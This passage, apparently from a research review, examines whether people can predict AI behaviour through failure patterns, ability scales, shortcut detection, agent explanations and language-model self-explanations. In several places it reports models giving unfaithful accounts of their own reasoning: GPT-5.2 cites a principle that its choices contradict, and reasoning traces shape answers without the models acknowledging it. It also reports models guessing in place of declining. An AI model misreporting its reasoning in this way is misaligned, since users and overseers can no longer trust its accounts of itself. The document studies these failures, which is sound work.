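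GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries and passed the 16-answer test on 92.4 per cent of the sets. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 91.2 per cent of single tries but passed the test on only 63.0 per cent of the sets. These figures do not show how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only problems that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong.

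When one of the 12 best models had trouble with a set of four variants, it usually had trouble with only one and solved the other three every time. Failing one variant was only weak evidence that it would fail another. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on the 16-answer test came from problems that a model got right only some of the time. These errors are much rarer than those in Bansal and colleagues' game, but they resemble the inconsistent errors that players could hardly learn. A user who has seen a model solve three variants of a problem has no good way to know whether it will fail the fourth.

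At a coarser level, the failures followed a pattern that users could learn. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or direction or by miscounting objects. A short behaviour description telling users to check anything that requires counting objects in a picture would be useful. Users are unlikely to work this out themselves, because people find such tasks easy. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people did best on problems about images, with 84 per cent correct, and worst on mathematical and rule-following ones, with 76 per cent. The order was reversed for the models, which scored 83 per cent on images and 98 per cent on the mathematical ones. People and models answered partly different sets of problems, so only the order can be compared.

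How hard people find a question is a better guide to how well a model will do when the questions are of the same kind. *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, found that models generally did better on puzzles that more people had solved. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 puzzles that all the human judges had missed. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of scientific experiments more accurately for experiments that people had rated easier. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes an exception, a Japanese quiz question whose answer is "lantern". Two-thirds of people got it right, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

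### Scales of ability

If people's sense of difficulty misleads them when they move between kinds of task, a better measure might separate the demands that a task makes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built 18 scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs, along with five areas of knowledge. Two more scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it contains, because ten easy sums marked as one question are harder to get right than one easy sum, but they don't require better arithmetic. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and the highest category is "5 or more".

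GPT-4o used written guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from existing tests on every scale. Its ratings of a sample agreed closely with the consensus of five people. The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions. They defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can both predict and explain a failure. In a simplified example with four scales, suppose the model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its ability on the second scale is only 2 and the question's demand is 4, a gap that an average score would not show.

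To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, the researchers trained a program on the demand ratings plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Given one question that a model had answered correctly and one that it had not, the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 84 per cent of the time. Its probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about one percentage point on average. A language model trained on the full text of the questions did no better, and the researchers report that the demand ratings had a particular advantage on new tasks and new tests.

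That makes the scales one of the more promising ways to meet DARPA's demand for an account of a system's strengths and weaknesses. But a program made these predictions, and nobody has shown that a user could make them from a profile of 18 numbers. In the apartment experiments, people struggled to use a formula with only eight features. A developer could instead let the program make the prediction and show the user only the result, such as a warning that the model often fails at similar questions.

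Kelly and colleagues' results also show that the scales can miss differences in how a model performs on similar problems. Four close variants of one problem have nearly the same demands, so the scales would give them nearly the same chance of success, even if a model always solves three and fails the fourth. An ability of 4 also means success on only half the questions at that level, while a user making a high-stakes decision may want 99 per cent. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales for another purpose, choosing small sets of test questions that can replace larger ones.

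### Systems that signal their own limits

If users cannot learn where a system fails, the system might warn them, as NIST's knowledge-limits principle requires. A language model can do this by declining to answer when it would otherwise have to guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess, using a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of guesses among the questions a model did not answer correctly.

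Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). The other rates in the table come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). The last column is a calculation of how many of the answers a user received would be wrong if every model answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among those given, if 60% of all questions were answered correctly |
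|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 3% |

So if two models had equal knowledge, a user could rely on nearly every answer from the one with Argon's hallucination rate, but would have to check the answers from the one with Astra's. The hallucination rate is not enough by itself to choose a model, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A low rate on factual questions also does not guarantee reliability on other tasks. Astra was the most reliable of the 18 models on Kelly and colleagues' simple problems, while Argon passed the 16-answer test on only 76.6 per cent of the sets.

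A model can also express doubt about its answer. In Kelly and colleagues' analysis, which relied on an AI judge, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the failures the judge examined, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right. If Anthropic's models hedge just as often on correct answers, their doubts do not help users find the errors.

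A model's own rating of a question's difficulty is also a poor guide to whether it will answer correctly. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of tasks from a graduate economics exam without solving them, and the ratings predicted their success poorly. *SciPredict* found that models' stated confidence was a similarly poor predictor of their accuracy, although people's difficulty ratings of the same questions did track the models' accuracy.

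Researchers can try looking inside a model instead of relying on its own statements. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses probes, small programs that read a network's internal activity before it starts to answer, to predict whether it will succeed. The paper distinguishes predicting how hard people find a question from predicting how often a particular model gets it right. A user deciding whether to check an answer needs to know how likely the model is to be right, which on problems about images can be very different from what people would expect.

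## Anticipating a system in situations that differ from those explained

Ability scores, failure rates and behaviour descriptions all summarise past tests. DARPA's test operator has to decide whether to send a vehicle on a mission unlike any of those tests, and other users face a milder form of this problem whenever their system operates in a new situation. How much an explanation helps depends on how new the situation is and whether the explanation correctly identifies what determines the system's output.

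### Grades of novelty

| New situation | Example | What a user needs from an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Another input of the same kind | The next applicant at the same branch | A pattern that holds among such applicants |
| A nearby altered input | Applicant A without the job | Which features the output depends on, and how they combine |
| A shifted population or setting | Applicants in a country the lender has just entered | The same, plus how the model treats values and combinations that used to be rare |
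| An agent pursuing a goal in a new environment | A vehicle on its first icy mission | What the agent is after, what it can detect and what it can do |

Users can predict a system's output for another input of the same kind from any pattern that holds among such cases, whether or not the system uses it. Suppose everyone with large savings at the invented lender holds a gold card, and nobody else does. A loan officer who believes that the lender approves anyone with a gold card, or with both a job and an income, will predict every decision correctly, although the lender does not consider cards.

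The mistake becomes apparent when one fact changes. If a rejected applicant gets a gold card but no savings, the officer will expect an approval, but the lender will refuse again. If the bank sends gold cards to all its customers, the officer will expect the lender to approve everybody. It will still approve only five of the eight equally common kinds of applicant, so the officer's accuracy will fall from 100 to 62.5 per cent. An officer who knew that savings were what counted would still be right every time.

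An explanation that names a cause therefore helps users predict the system in more situations than one that names a correlate. The link between savings and approval is built into the model and lasts until someone changes the model, whereas the link between cards and savings depended on the customers and could change whenever they did.

"Cause" here means a cause of the system's output, which may have no lasting connection with the right answer. Researchers call a feature a shortcut or a spurious correlation if a model relies on it but it only happened to accompany the right answer in training, like the admired actor's name in the film reviews. Shortcuts become dangerous under distribution shift, when the inputs a system receives differ from those it was trained or explained on. An explanation that correctly identifies a shortcut lets the user work out both what the system will do and when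 it will be wrong.

An agent in a new environment may face choices unlike any it has made before, so a list of the features that influenced its earlier choices is not enough to predict what it will do. An operator who has only seen a vehicle slow down on wet roads can't tell how it will drive on ice. If the operator also knows that the vehicle balances speed against crash risk, and that its sensors can't distinguish ice from water, they can reasonably expect it to drive on ice as it does in rain.

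### A shortcut that people could see

In the best-known case where explanations helped, Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 students a classifier that relied on snow to distinguish wolves from huskies. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the classifier's outputs, the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

The students could have noticed the classifier's reliance on snow without LIME by comparing its two mistakes in the ten pictures. It called a husky in snow a wolf, and a wolf without snow a husky. Nearly half of the students did consider snow, but they had all speculated about other patterns too, and the explanations made them much more certain.

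What the students learned would have carried over well to new pictures, though not perfectly. On 60 more images, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. A student who concluded that it detects snow would probably have misjudged its output for a husky on pale sand. The researchers did not ask the students to predict new outputs, so the experiment shows that the students identified the shortcut, but not how well they could use it to predict them.

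In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people without technical training could recognise features that would not carry over to new data. They used their classifier of messages about atheism and Christianity, which did badly on real web pages because it relied on words from message headers. Online workers looked at ten messages with explanations of the classifier's predictions and marked words it should not use. The researchers removed those words, retrained the classifier, and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages. The workers did not know those pages existed and only needed to know that a word like "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

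### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Snow and header words are easy to recognise once something points to them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined what happens when users do not know what the shortcut might be. In its example, an engineer receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that the model relies on a tag that appears on some hospital images.

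The researchers built shortcuts into their models so that they would know the right answer. For instance, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray from a child who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to sort X-rays by age group. To check that the model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to other X-rays and counted how often the output changed to "pre-puberty". They treated a model as dependent on a shortcut if the output changed more than 85 per cent of the time, and as sound if it changed less than 10 per cent of the time for every shortcut they tried.

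They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a classifier of dog breeds. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. Some saw no explanations, and the others saw one of three kinds: heat maps, scores for how much an output depended on concepts that somebody had chosen in advance, or the training pictures that had influenced the output most. These were the median ratings:

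| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, every kind of explanation lowered the median rating of the bad model from 4 to 3. That is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues do not count it as a rejection. People who saw influential training pictures also gave the sound model a 3, so their doubt was not specific to the bad model. Only the group with both a warning and concept scores rejected the bad model. Concept scores are also the method that depends most on prior suspicion, because somebody has to think of "hospital tag" as a concept before a program can score it.

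Tests without participants help explain these results. When an X-ray contained the tag and the model relied on it, the heat maps usually highlighted it. But they often highlighted the tag even when the model ignored it, so a user could easily have rejected a sound model. X-rays without the tag had no tag to highlight, so a user who saw only those images would have had no hint of the problem. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the heat-map methods revealed it reliably.

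Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users of heat maps to choose inputs that contain the suspected shortcut and to explain the output associated with it. This uses explanations to confirm a suspicion the user already has. A user who can run the model could instead add the tag to some ordinary X-rays and see whether the output changes, as the researchers did.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to measure whether an explanation method can detect unknown shortcuts, and argues that some methods may be effective. But even if an explanation contains signs of a shortcut, a user has to notice them and realise what they mean. The students who looked at wolves and huskies were unusually well placed to do so, because they had studied machine learning, they knew what wolves look like, and the shortcut filled much of the picture.

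### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

General explanations, such as surrogates and other simplified descriptions, may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers usually build and check them on familiar inputs, and an explanation that closely matches the system there may not match it elsewhere. The savings-only rule for the lender became less accurate when people like applicant A became more common. The officer could have known about that exception beforehand, but some exceptions do not appear until the inputs change.

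Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, demonstrated this with small language models trained on strings of brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, and each closing bracket had to match the most recent one still open. In training, brackets were nested at most ten levels deep. The trained models made almost no mistakes on new arrangements of brackets, but on strings with deeper nesting they were right about 75 per cent of the time.

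The researchers then replaced part of each model with a simpler version, of the kind people use to describe how a network works. In one test, they compressed the numbers that determine which earlier bracket the model attends to, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On new arrangements, it often went wrong where the original was right, so anyone who relied on it would have expected errors that the original did not make.

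The researchers also tried a simplification that forced the model to attend to only one earlier bracket at a time. This version had the opposite fault, since it would have made a user overconfident. It agreed closely with the original on new arrangements but did slightly better than the original on the deeper strings. Matching the original on one kind of unfamiliar input is therefore little guarantee that a simplification will match it on another.

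Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplified models keep the coarse features of the original and lose finer ones. For example, a version that tracks whether the number of open brackets is odd or even may do perfectly well on easy strings, but it discards the more exact information that the original needs for harder ones.

A similar but less uniform pattern appeared in larger models trained only on Java functions to predict the next character of computer code. The simplified versions matched these models less well on other programming languages than on Java, but did not become less accurate on Java functions with deeper nesting. The worst results came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75 per cent on Java and to as little as 61 per cent on the other languages.

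The experiments used only small models and involved no human participants. Still, they give users good reason to ask under what conditions a surrogate's agreement with the original model was measured. A bank that enters a new country should check its surrogate again on applicants from that country before loan officers use it there. DARPA's operator can't always get an equivalent check, because there may be no data from the new conditions.

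### Agents in games and on drone missions

Researchers have explained classifiers much more often than agents. Agents are also harder to explain, since an action may make sense only because of a reward that comes many moves later.

The study closest to the operator's problem is *Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021). It describes a system that helps users decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better for delivering supplies to units in mountainous country. The system compares what each drone does, gives reasons based on what each is good at, and marks risks on a map. The risks vary with the terrain and the aims of the mission, so users must learn something general about the drones to choose well. In an experiment, giving participants explanations after they made their decisions had only a small effect on their ability to work out by themselves which drone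 was better.

Stefik and colleagues concluded that explanations would be more useful before a decision. This is sensible advice for designers, but it changes the purpose of the explanation. A user who reads a comparison of two flight plans can choose the safer one without learning anything about the drones, and will need another comparison for the next mission. That may be good enough if the system can always plan the mission first and describes the risks correctly.

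In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) at Oregon State University summarise an experiment in which 124 people watched an agent control a tank in a strategy game. At each of 14 points, the agent had to attack one of four areas. Participants predicted its choice, then saw what it did and, depending on their group, an explanation. One group saw heat maps of what the agent attended to, another saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward it expected from each option, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

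At the end, participants wrote how they thought the agent worked. Only those who had seen both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who had seen none. The reward bars helped more than the heat maps with predicting the next move, but results varied greatly between decisions, and no group showed signs of improving during the session. The later decisions may have been harder, which could have hidden some learning. Even so, what people learned from one move seems to have helped little with the next, although the game was simple, with four options and no change of setting.

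Dodge and colleagues then changed how people used explanations by adapting the after-action review, which the US Army has used since the 1970s. In these reviews, soldiers compare what should have happened in an exercise with what did happen. In the AI version, participants write down what they think should happen before each decision or group of decisions. They then watch the agent, describe what it did and why, and record what they have learned.

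In a test, experienced strategy-game players who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with an agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for those who did not. They found more of the ten real flaws, and a higher proportion of the problems they reported were real. Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from the procedure. The researchers suspect that making predictions kept people actively engaged, but they did not test that step separately. They also did not ask participants to predict the agent's behaviour in a new game. Finding the flaws in an agent's reasoning should help people make such predictions, but the experiment doesn't establish how much.

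Explanations also have to contend with what users already believe. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), an account of work by the company Charles River Analytics in DARPA's programme, describes an experiment in which people played a small StarCraft II game with the help of AI agents. The researchers recorded participants' performance and mental models when they played alone, with an agent, and with an agent after receiving explanations. The team reported having to overcome "impressively wrong mental models". Explanations improved both the mental models and the players' performance, and the team found no evidence that either improved significantly without them. Working with an agent may therefore not be enough to correct a wrong idea of how it behaves.

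#### Showing moves or showing priorities

If users can see only a small part of an agent's behaviour, it matters which part. In an experiment, Huber, Weitz and colleagues showed 133 people short video clips of three agents playing Pacman (*Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, first published in 2021). One agent had learned from the normal score, one from rewards only for eating power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by a ghost.

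Some participants saw clips from randomly chosen moments in the game. Others saw a summary of the agent's strategy, made up of moments a program had picked because the choice of action mattered most. The program compared the agent's estimated rewards for its best and second-best actions, and it avoided moments that looked alike. Half of each group also saw heat maps of the agent's attention at each move.

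Participants then chose the better player in each of three pairs of agents. Without heat maps, those who saw random clips averaged about 1.6 correct choices out of three, and those who saw the summaries averaged 2.1. Guessing would give 1.5. The summaries also helped people identify which objects mattered to an agent. Adding heat maps brought no significant improvement in either task, although there were signs that they helped people describe the agents' strategies.

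Most participants did not mention the heat maps when they justified their answers. One participant did not know whether it was better for an agent to look around the maze or to concentrate on a small area. Huber and colleagues point out that someone viewing a heat map of a wolf or husky only has to identify an object, whereas someone viewing one of Pacman must also work out how an object affects the agent's long-term plans.

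It would be easy to conclude that general explanations suit agents better than explanations of single moves. A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests otherwise. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the summaries but replaced the heat maps with a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected from a move. They trained the agents to estimate each kind of reward separately and to choose the action with the highest total:

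Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + ... + Qₙ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and each term is the future reward of one kind that the agent expects if it takes that action. In a simulation of motorway driving with three kinds of reward, an agent nicknamed "Fast and Furious" received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane. "The Good Citizen" received 1, 3 and 8 points, respectively.

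People had to work out each agent's priorities, and the breakdowns of single moves helped them more than the summaries did. The summaries also helped in Pacman, and people did best with both kinds of explanation when two of an agent's priorities were close in strength. The breakdowns are also faithful by design, because the agent adds up these figures to choose its action.

The results of both experiments make sense if users mainly need to know an agent's goals. The Pacman heat maps showed where the agent was looking, which is only indirectly related to its goals. The summaries showed what an agent did in high-stakes situations, and the reward bars showed its priorities directly. Someone who knows that an agent prioritises speed far more than its lane can reasonably guess how it will behave on a road they have never seen.

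But the guess could still be wrong. These experiments did not test it, since participants named the priorities of agents in the same game or on the same simulated road. An agent's expected rewards are also estimates learned in familiar conditions. On an icy road, an explanation might correctly show that a vehicle is speeding up because it expects to arrive sooner, even though its estimate of the crash risk is badly wrong.

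### Chatbots and commercial agents

Many people now configure AI systems themselves, often by writing a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a language model receives before a conversation begins. The writer has to anticipate how the chatbot will behave in future conversations. For example, an instruction to be supportive might produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea.

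Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, asked 80 people to design an emotional support chatbot. Participants wrote a system prompt and predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and could revise the prompt at any time. Before the chat, 42 of them saw a circular chart of the chatbot's traits, as predicted from the model's internal activity.

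To make the chart, the researchers first had the model answer questions while following instructions to show a trait, and again while following instructions to show its opposite. The difference between the model's average internal activity in the two cases gave them a direction for that trait, written b. They then took the model's activity at the end of a participant's system prompt, a, and measured how far it pointed in that direction:

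s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

A high sycophancy score, for instance, means the model's internal state after processing the prompt resembles its state when instructed to flatter.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. On average, people expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. Still, those who expected more empathy generally had chatbots with higher empathy scores, and the same was true of the other traits. Participants were better at judging which prompts would produce more of a trait than at judging how much of it they would produce.

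These errors were measured against the scores, and nobody compared participants' predictions with what the chatbots wrote. The scores were of uneven quality. When the researchers computed them for prompts that asked for a trait at five levels, the requested level explained 73 to 90 per cent of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained a little over half for sycophancy and 34 per cent for making things up. Karny and colleagues also warn that converting participants' ratings to the scores' scale may have exaggerated some of the errors.

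The chart changed very little. People who saw it wrote about as many versions of their prompt as people who did not, 1.64 and 1.58 on average, and ended up with similar chatbots. They were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. The change in trust did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the chart reported more trust in the chatbot after the chat, averaging 5.60 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.13, but they had also been slightly more trusting before they saw it. Still, they rated the chart's helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7.

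Participants made their predictions before the chart appeared and did not repeat them, so the study did not test whether seeing the chart makes predictions more accurate. One participant's comment suggests that it might help some people. This participant had asked for truth and honesty and noticed that the chart gave them little weight, and the chatbot then presented false information. Emotional support may also have been too easy a task to reveal a benefit, since most sensible prompts would produce an acceptable chatbot.

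Language-model agents can surprise even the companies that build them. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' unexpected actions.

Ordinary users have much less information to judge from. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people try two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants often used chatbots, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

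Participants generally managed these tasks, which the researchers had chosen because they were simple. But the products gave them few clues in advance, so they built their mental models from what the agents did. Some thought they had to give instructions one step at a time, and the agent then treated the first step as the whole job. Others wrote long, detailed prompts because they were afraid of setting off a lot of unwanted work. Several were pleasantly surprised by how much an agent could do with very little instruction.

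Operator sometimes asked participants to take control of its browser so that they could sign in to a website. Some took this as a request to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "you're throwing the job back at me". Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked automated visitors. Operator usually then froze without showing an error message. Some people did not realise anything had gone wrong, while others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. None of these beliefs would have helped them predict when another error would occur.

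The study did not measure predictions, and newer agents may well get stuck less often. Its findings about Manus are more likely to last, because they concern what people do with a detailed record of an agent's work. Manus displayed its plan, a log of its actions and a live view of its computer. Some participants wanted this information to supervise the agent, and others wanted only the finished product, but both groups found the log hard to follow because the important steps were mixed in with routine ones. One participant, seeing how many progress reports Manus produced, wondered whether hiding them would make it work faster.

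## Language models that explain themselves

People who found Manus's log hard to follow could instead have asked it for a short account of its work, which any language model will supply. A language model's own statement of why it gave an answer is called a self-explanation. It takes no special software to produce and no technical training to read, and users can ask follow-up questions about it. MYCIN's users could also get an explanation by typing WHY, but MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, whereas a language model generates its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text.

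### How the explanation comes about

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next word is, given all the text so far, and selects one. It can write an explanation before or after its answer. Asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, a model might first write that monkeys live for about 20 years and people for about 80, and then answer "no". Researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. The model might instead answer "no" first and then cite the two lifespans as a justification.

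A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it. The justification may still be correct, but the model would probably cite the two lifespans whether or not it had compared them. Reasoning written before the answer can influence it because the model computes the answer from text that includes that reasoning, but the model may not use it.

At first, people mostly got models to write out their reasoning by telling them to think step by step. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) distinguishes this from newer reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer. According to the paper, this reasoning shapes the answers but the models do not acknowledge it, which is a reason to be wary of what a model says about itself afterwards.

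A fluent explanation may not be faithful, because models learn to write explanations from text in which people explain human decisions, as Chen and colleagues point out. A model can therefore give the reasons a person would give even if its answer depended on something else. The false story about the loan applicant's low income in the earlier test cases could easily arise this way.

Reasoning written before the answer can also be a poor record of how the model reached it. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), researchers trained models on school mathematics problems with worked solutions whose validity could be checked. On the hardest problems, 31.6 per cent of the models' correct answers came with invalid working. Other models, trained on solutions swapped between unrelated problems, never produced valid working but still correctly answered 82 per cent of problems like those in their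 training. The paper does not conclude that the written reasoning was useless, because invalid working may still help a model, and a model may also do useful reasoning that it does not write down.

Even sensible reasoning may not show a reader which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small models from each point in their reasoning, 50 times per point, and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. When other language models tried to identify the important steps from the text, the more capable ones did better than a simple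 baseline but fell well short of what was possible.

Self-explanations could still help people predict a model's behaviour, since an incomplete or partly wrong explanation may contain the fact a user needs.

### The first prediction tests

In 2023 Chen and colleagues ran the first counterfactual simulation tests of free-text explanations. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich containing bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it is not. The explanation was factually sound and logically coherent, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

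People who followed GPT-4's explanations correctly predicted its answers to related yes-or-no questions 81 per cent of the time when it wrote the explanation before its original answer, and 84 per cent when it wrote the explanation afterwards. For GPT-3.5 the figure was about 77 per cent either way. These figures cover only questions to which an explanation implied an answer, so even where explanations should have been most useful, people who followed them predicted wrongly about one time in five. Chen and colleagues had expected explanations written before the answer to be the better guide, but found no clear difference.

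They also checked that the test could detect bad explanations. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, the share of correct predictions fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was barely correlated with how well it predicted the model's behaviour (about 0.02). Agreement among the raters was much higher, at about 0.38, so careless rating cannot explain the result. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the models' behaviour any easier to predict.

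The experiment did not include a comparison with people who saw no explanation. Readers might well have guessed many of GPT-4's answers from the question alone, so the 81 and 84 per cent figures do not show how much the explanations helped.

### Large gains for AI predictors

Mayne and colleagues made that comparison on a much larger scale, in the experiment described earlier in which five AI models stood in for users. The five had to predict the behaviour of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most cases were short descriptions of a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign.

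Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37 per cent of the largest possible improvement. Among the Qwen 3 models, this share grew steadily with size, from 11 per cent for the smallest to 36 per cent for the largest. There was no clear trend among the companies' leading models, and more reasoning before the answer brought little further improvement.

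The normalised gain varied widely by topic. It was 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for moral dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of people. Some models' explanations made predictions about the dilemmas worse, with a normalised gain of −30 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13 per cent for the smallest Gemma model, and 6 to 9 per cent for six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the two groups, the same principle required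 driving straight on, but GPT-5.2 swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar.

A preference for sparing women would explain both choices, but the model's explanation doesn't mention one. This was not the usual pattern. In predictions of people's income, misleading explanations were more common when the altered case differed in education or occupation, while changes in sex, race or age had no effect on how often they occurred. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant facts, and are not mainly hiding social bias.

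Explanations borrowed from unrelated models helped the predictors nearly as much as a model's own. The advantage of a model's own explanation ranged from 1.7 points of normalised gain for the Gemma 3 models to 4.3 for the GPT-5 models. Without explanations, the predictors were right about 70 per cent of the time, so an advantage of 3 points amounts to roughly one more correct prediction in a hundred. This is still evidence that models have information about themselves that an outsider cannot infer from the answer. Part of the advantage may come from reasoning available only to the model itself, but the Gemma models, which do not reason before answering, had an advantage too.

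### Small gains for people

Hong and Roth tested 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models regularly. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Their average confidence rose much more than this improvement justified, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

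The table compares them with Mayne and colleagues' five AI predictors.

| Who predicted | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |
| 28 people, Hong and Roth | 61.4% | 63.4% | 5% |

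The people had more room to improve than any of the AI models but improved the least. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

Chance is one of them. The volunteers made about 700 predictions in each condition, so the improvement is about 14 extra correct answers. Assuming the predictions are independent, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. The upper part of that range overlaps with the gains Mayne and colleagues measured. But people saw the explanations in the second phase of the experiment, so practice may have produced some of the 2 points.

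The two studies also used different material. One used patient records, which all list the same features, so an explanation that mentions chest pain will probably apply to the next patient too. The other, by Hong and Roth, used general-knowledge questions, and the answer to an altered question may depend on something the explanation didn't mention. The same contrast appeared with older methods, when Hase and Bansal's students gained 11 points from LIME on personal records but showed no clear gain on film reviews.

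The volunteers' comments show that they did well when an explanation stated a criterion that also settled the altered question. For example, one explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible pupils free or cheap lunches, and a participant used this to work out GPT-4's answer about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation depended on all conditions being right, so when the new question changed one, the participant was unsure whether GPT-4 would still think a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. Some details were distracting. One participant read a comparison between postal workers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how a persuasive detail can turn a correct guess into a wrong one.

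Unlike people, AI predictors may also have been too quick to expect a model's judgement to change. When a model judged both cases the same way, Mayne and colleagues' predictors wrongly expected a change between 17 and 39 per cent of the time without explanations, and between 12 and 20 per cent with them. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting this tendency. The volunteers often assumed that GPT-4 would answer a similar question in the same way, which is a sensible rule and leaves less for an explanation to correct.

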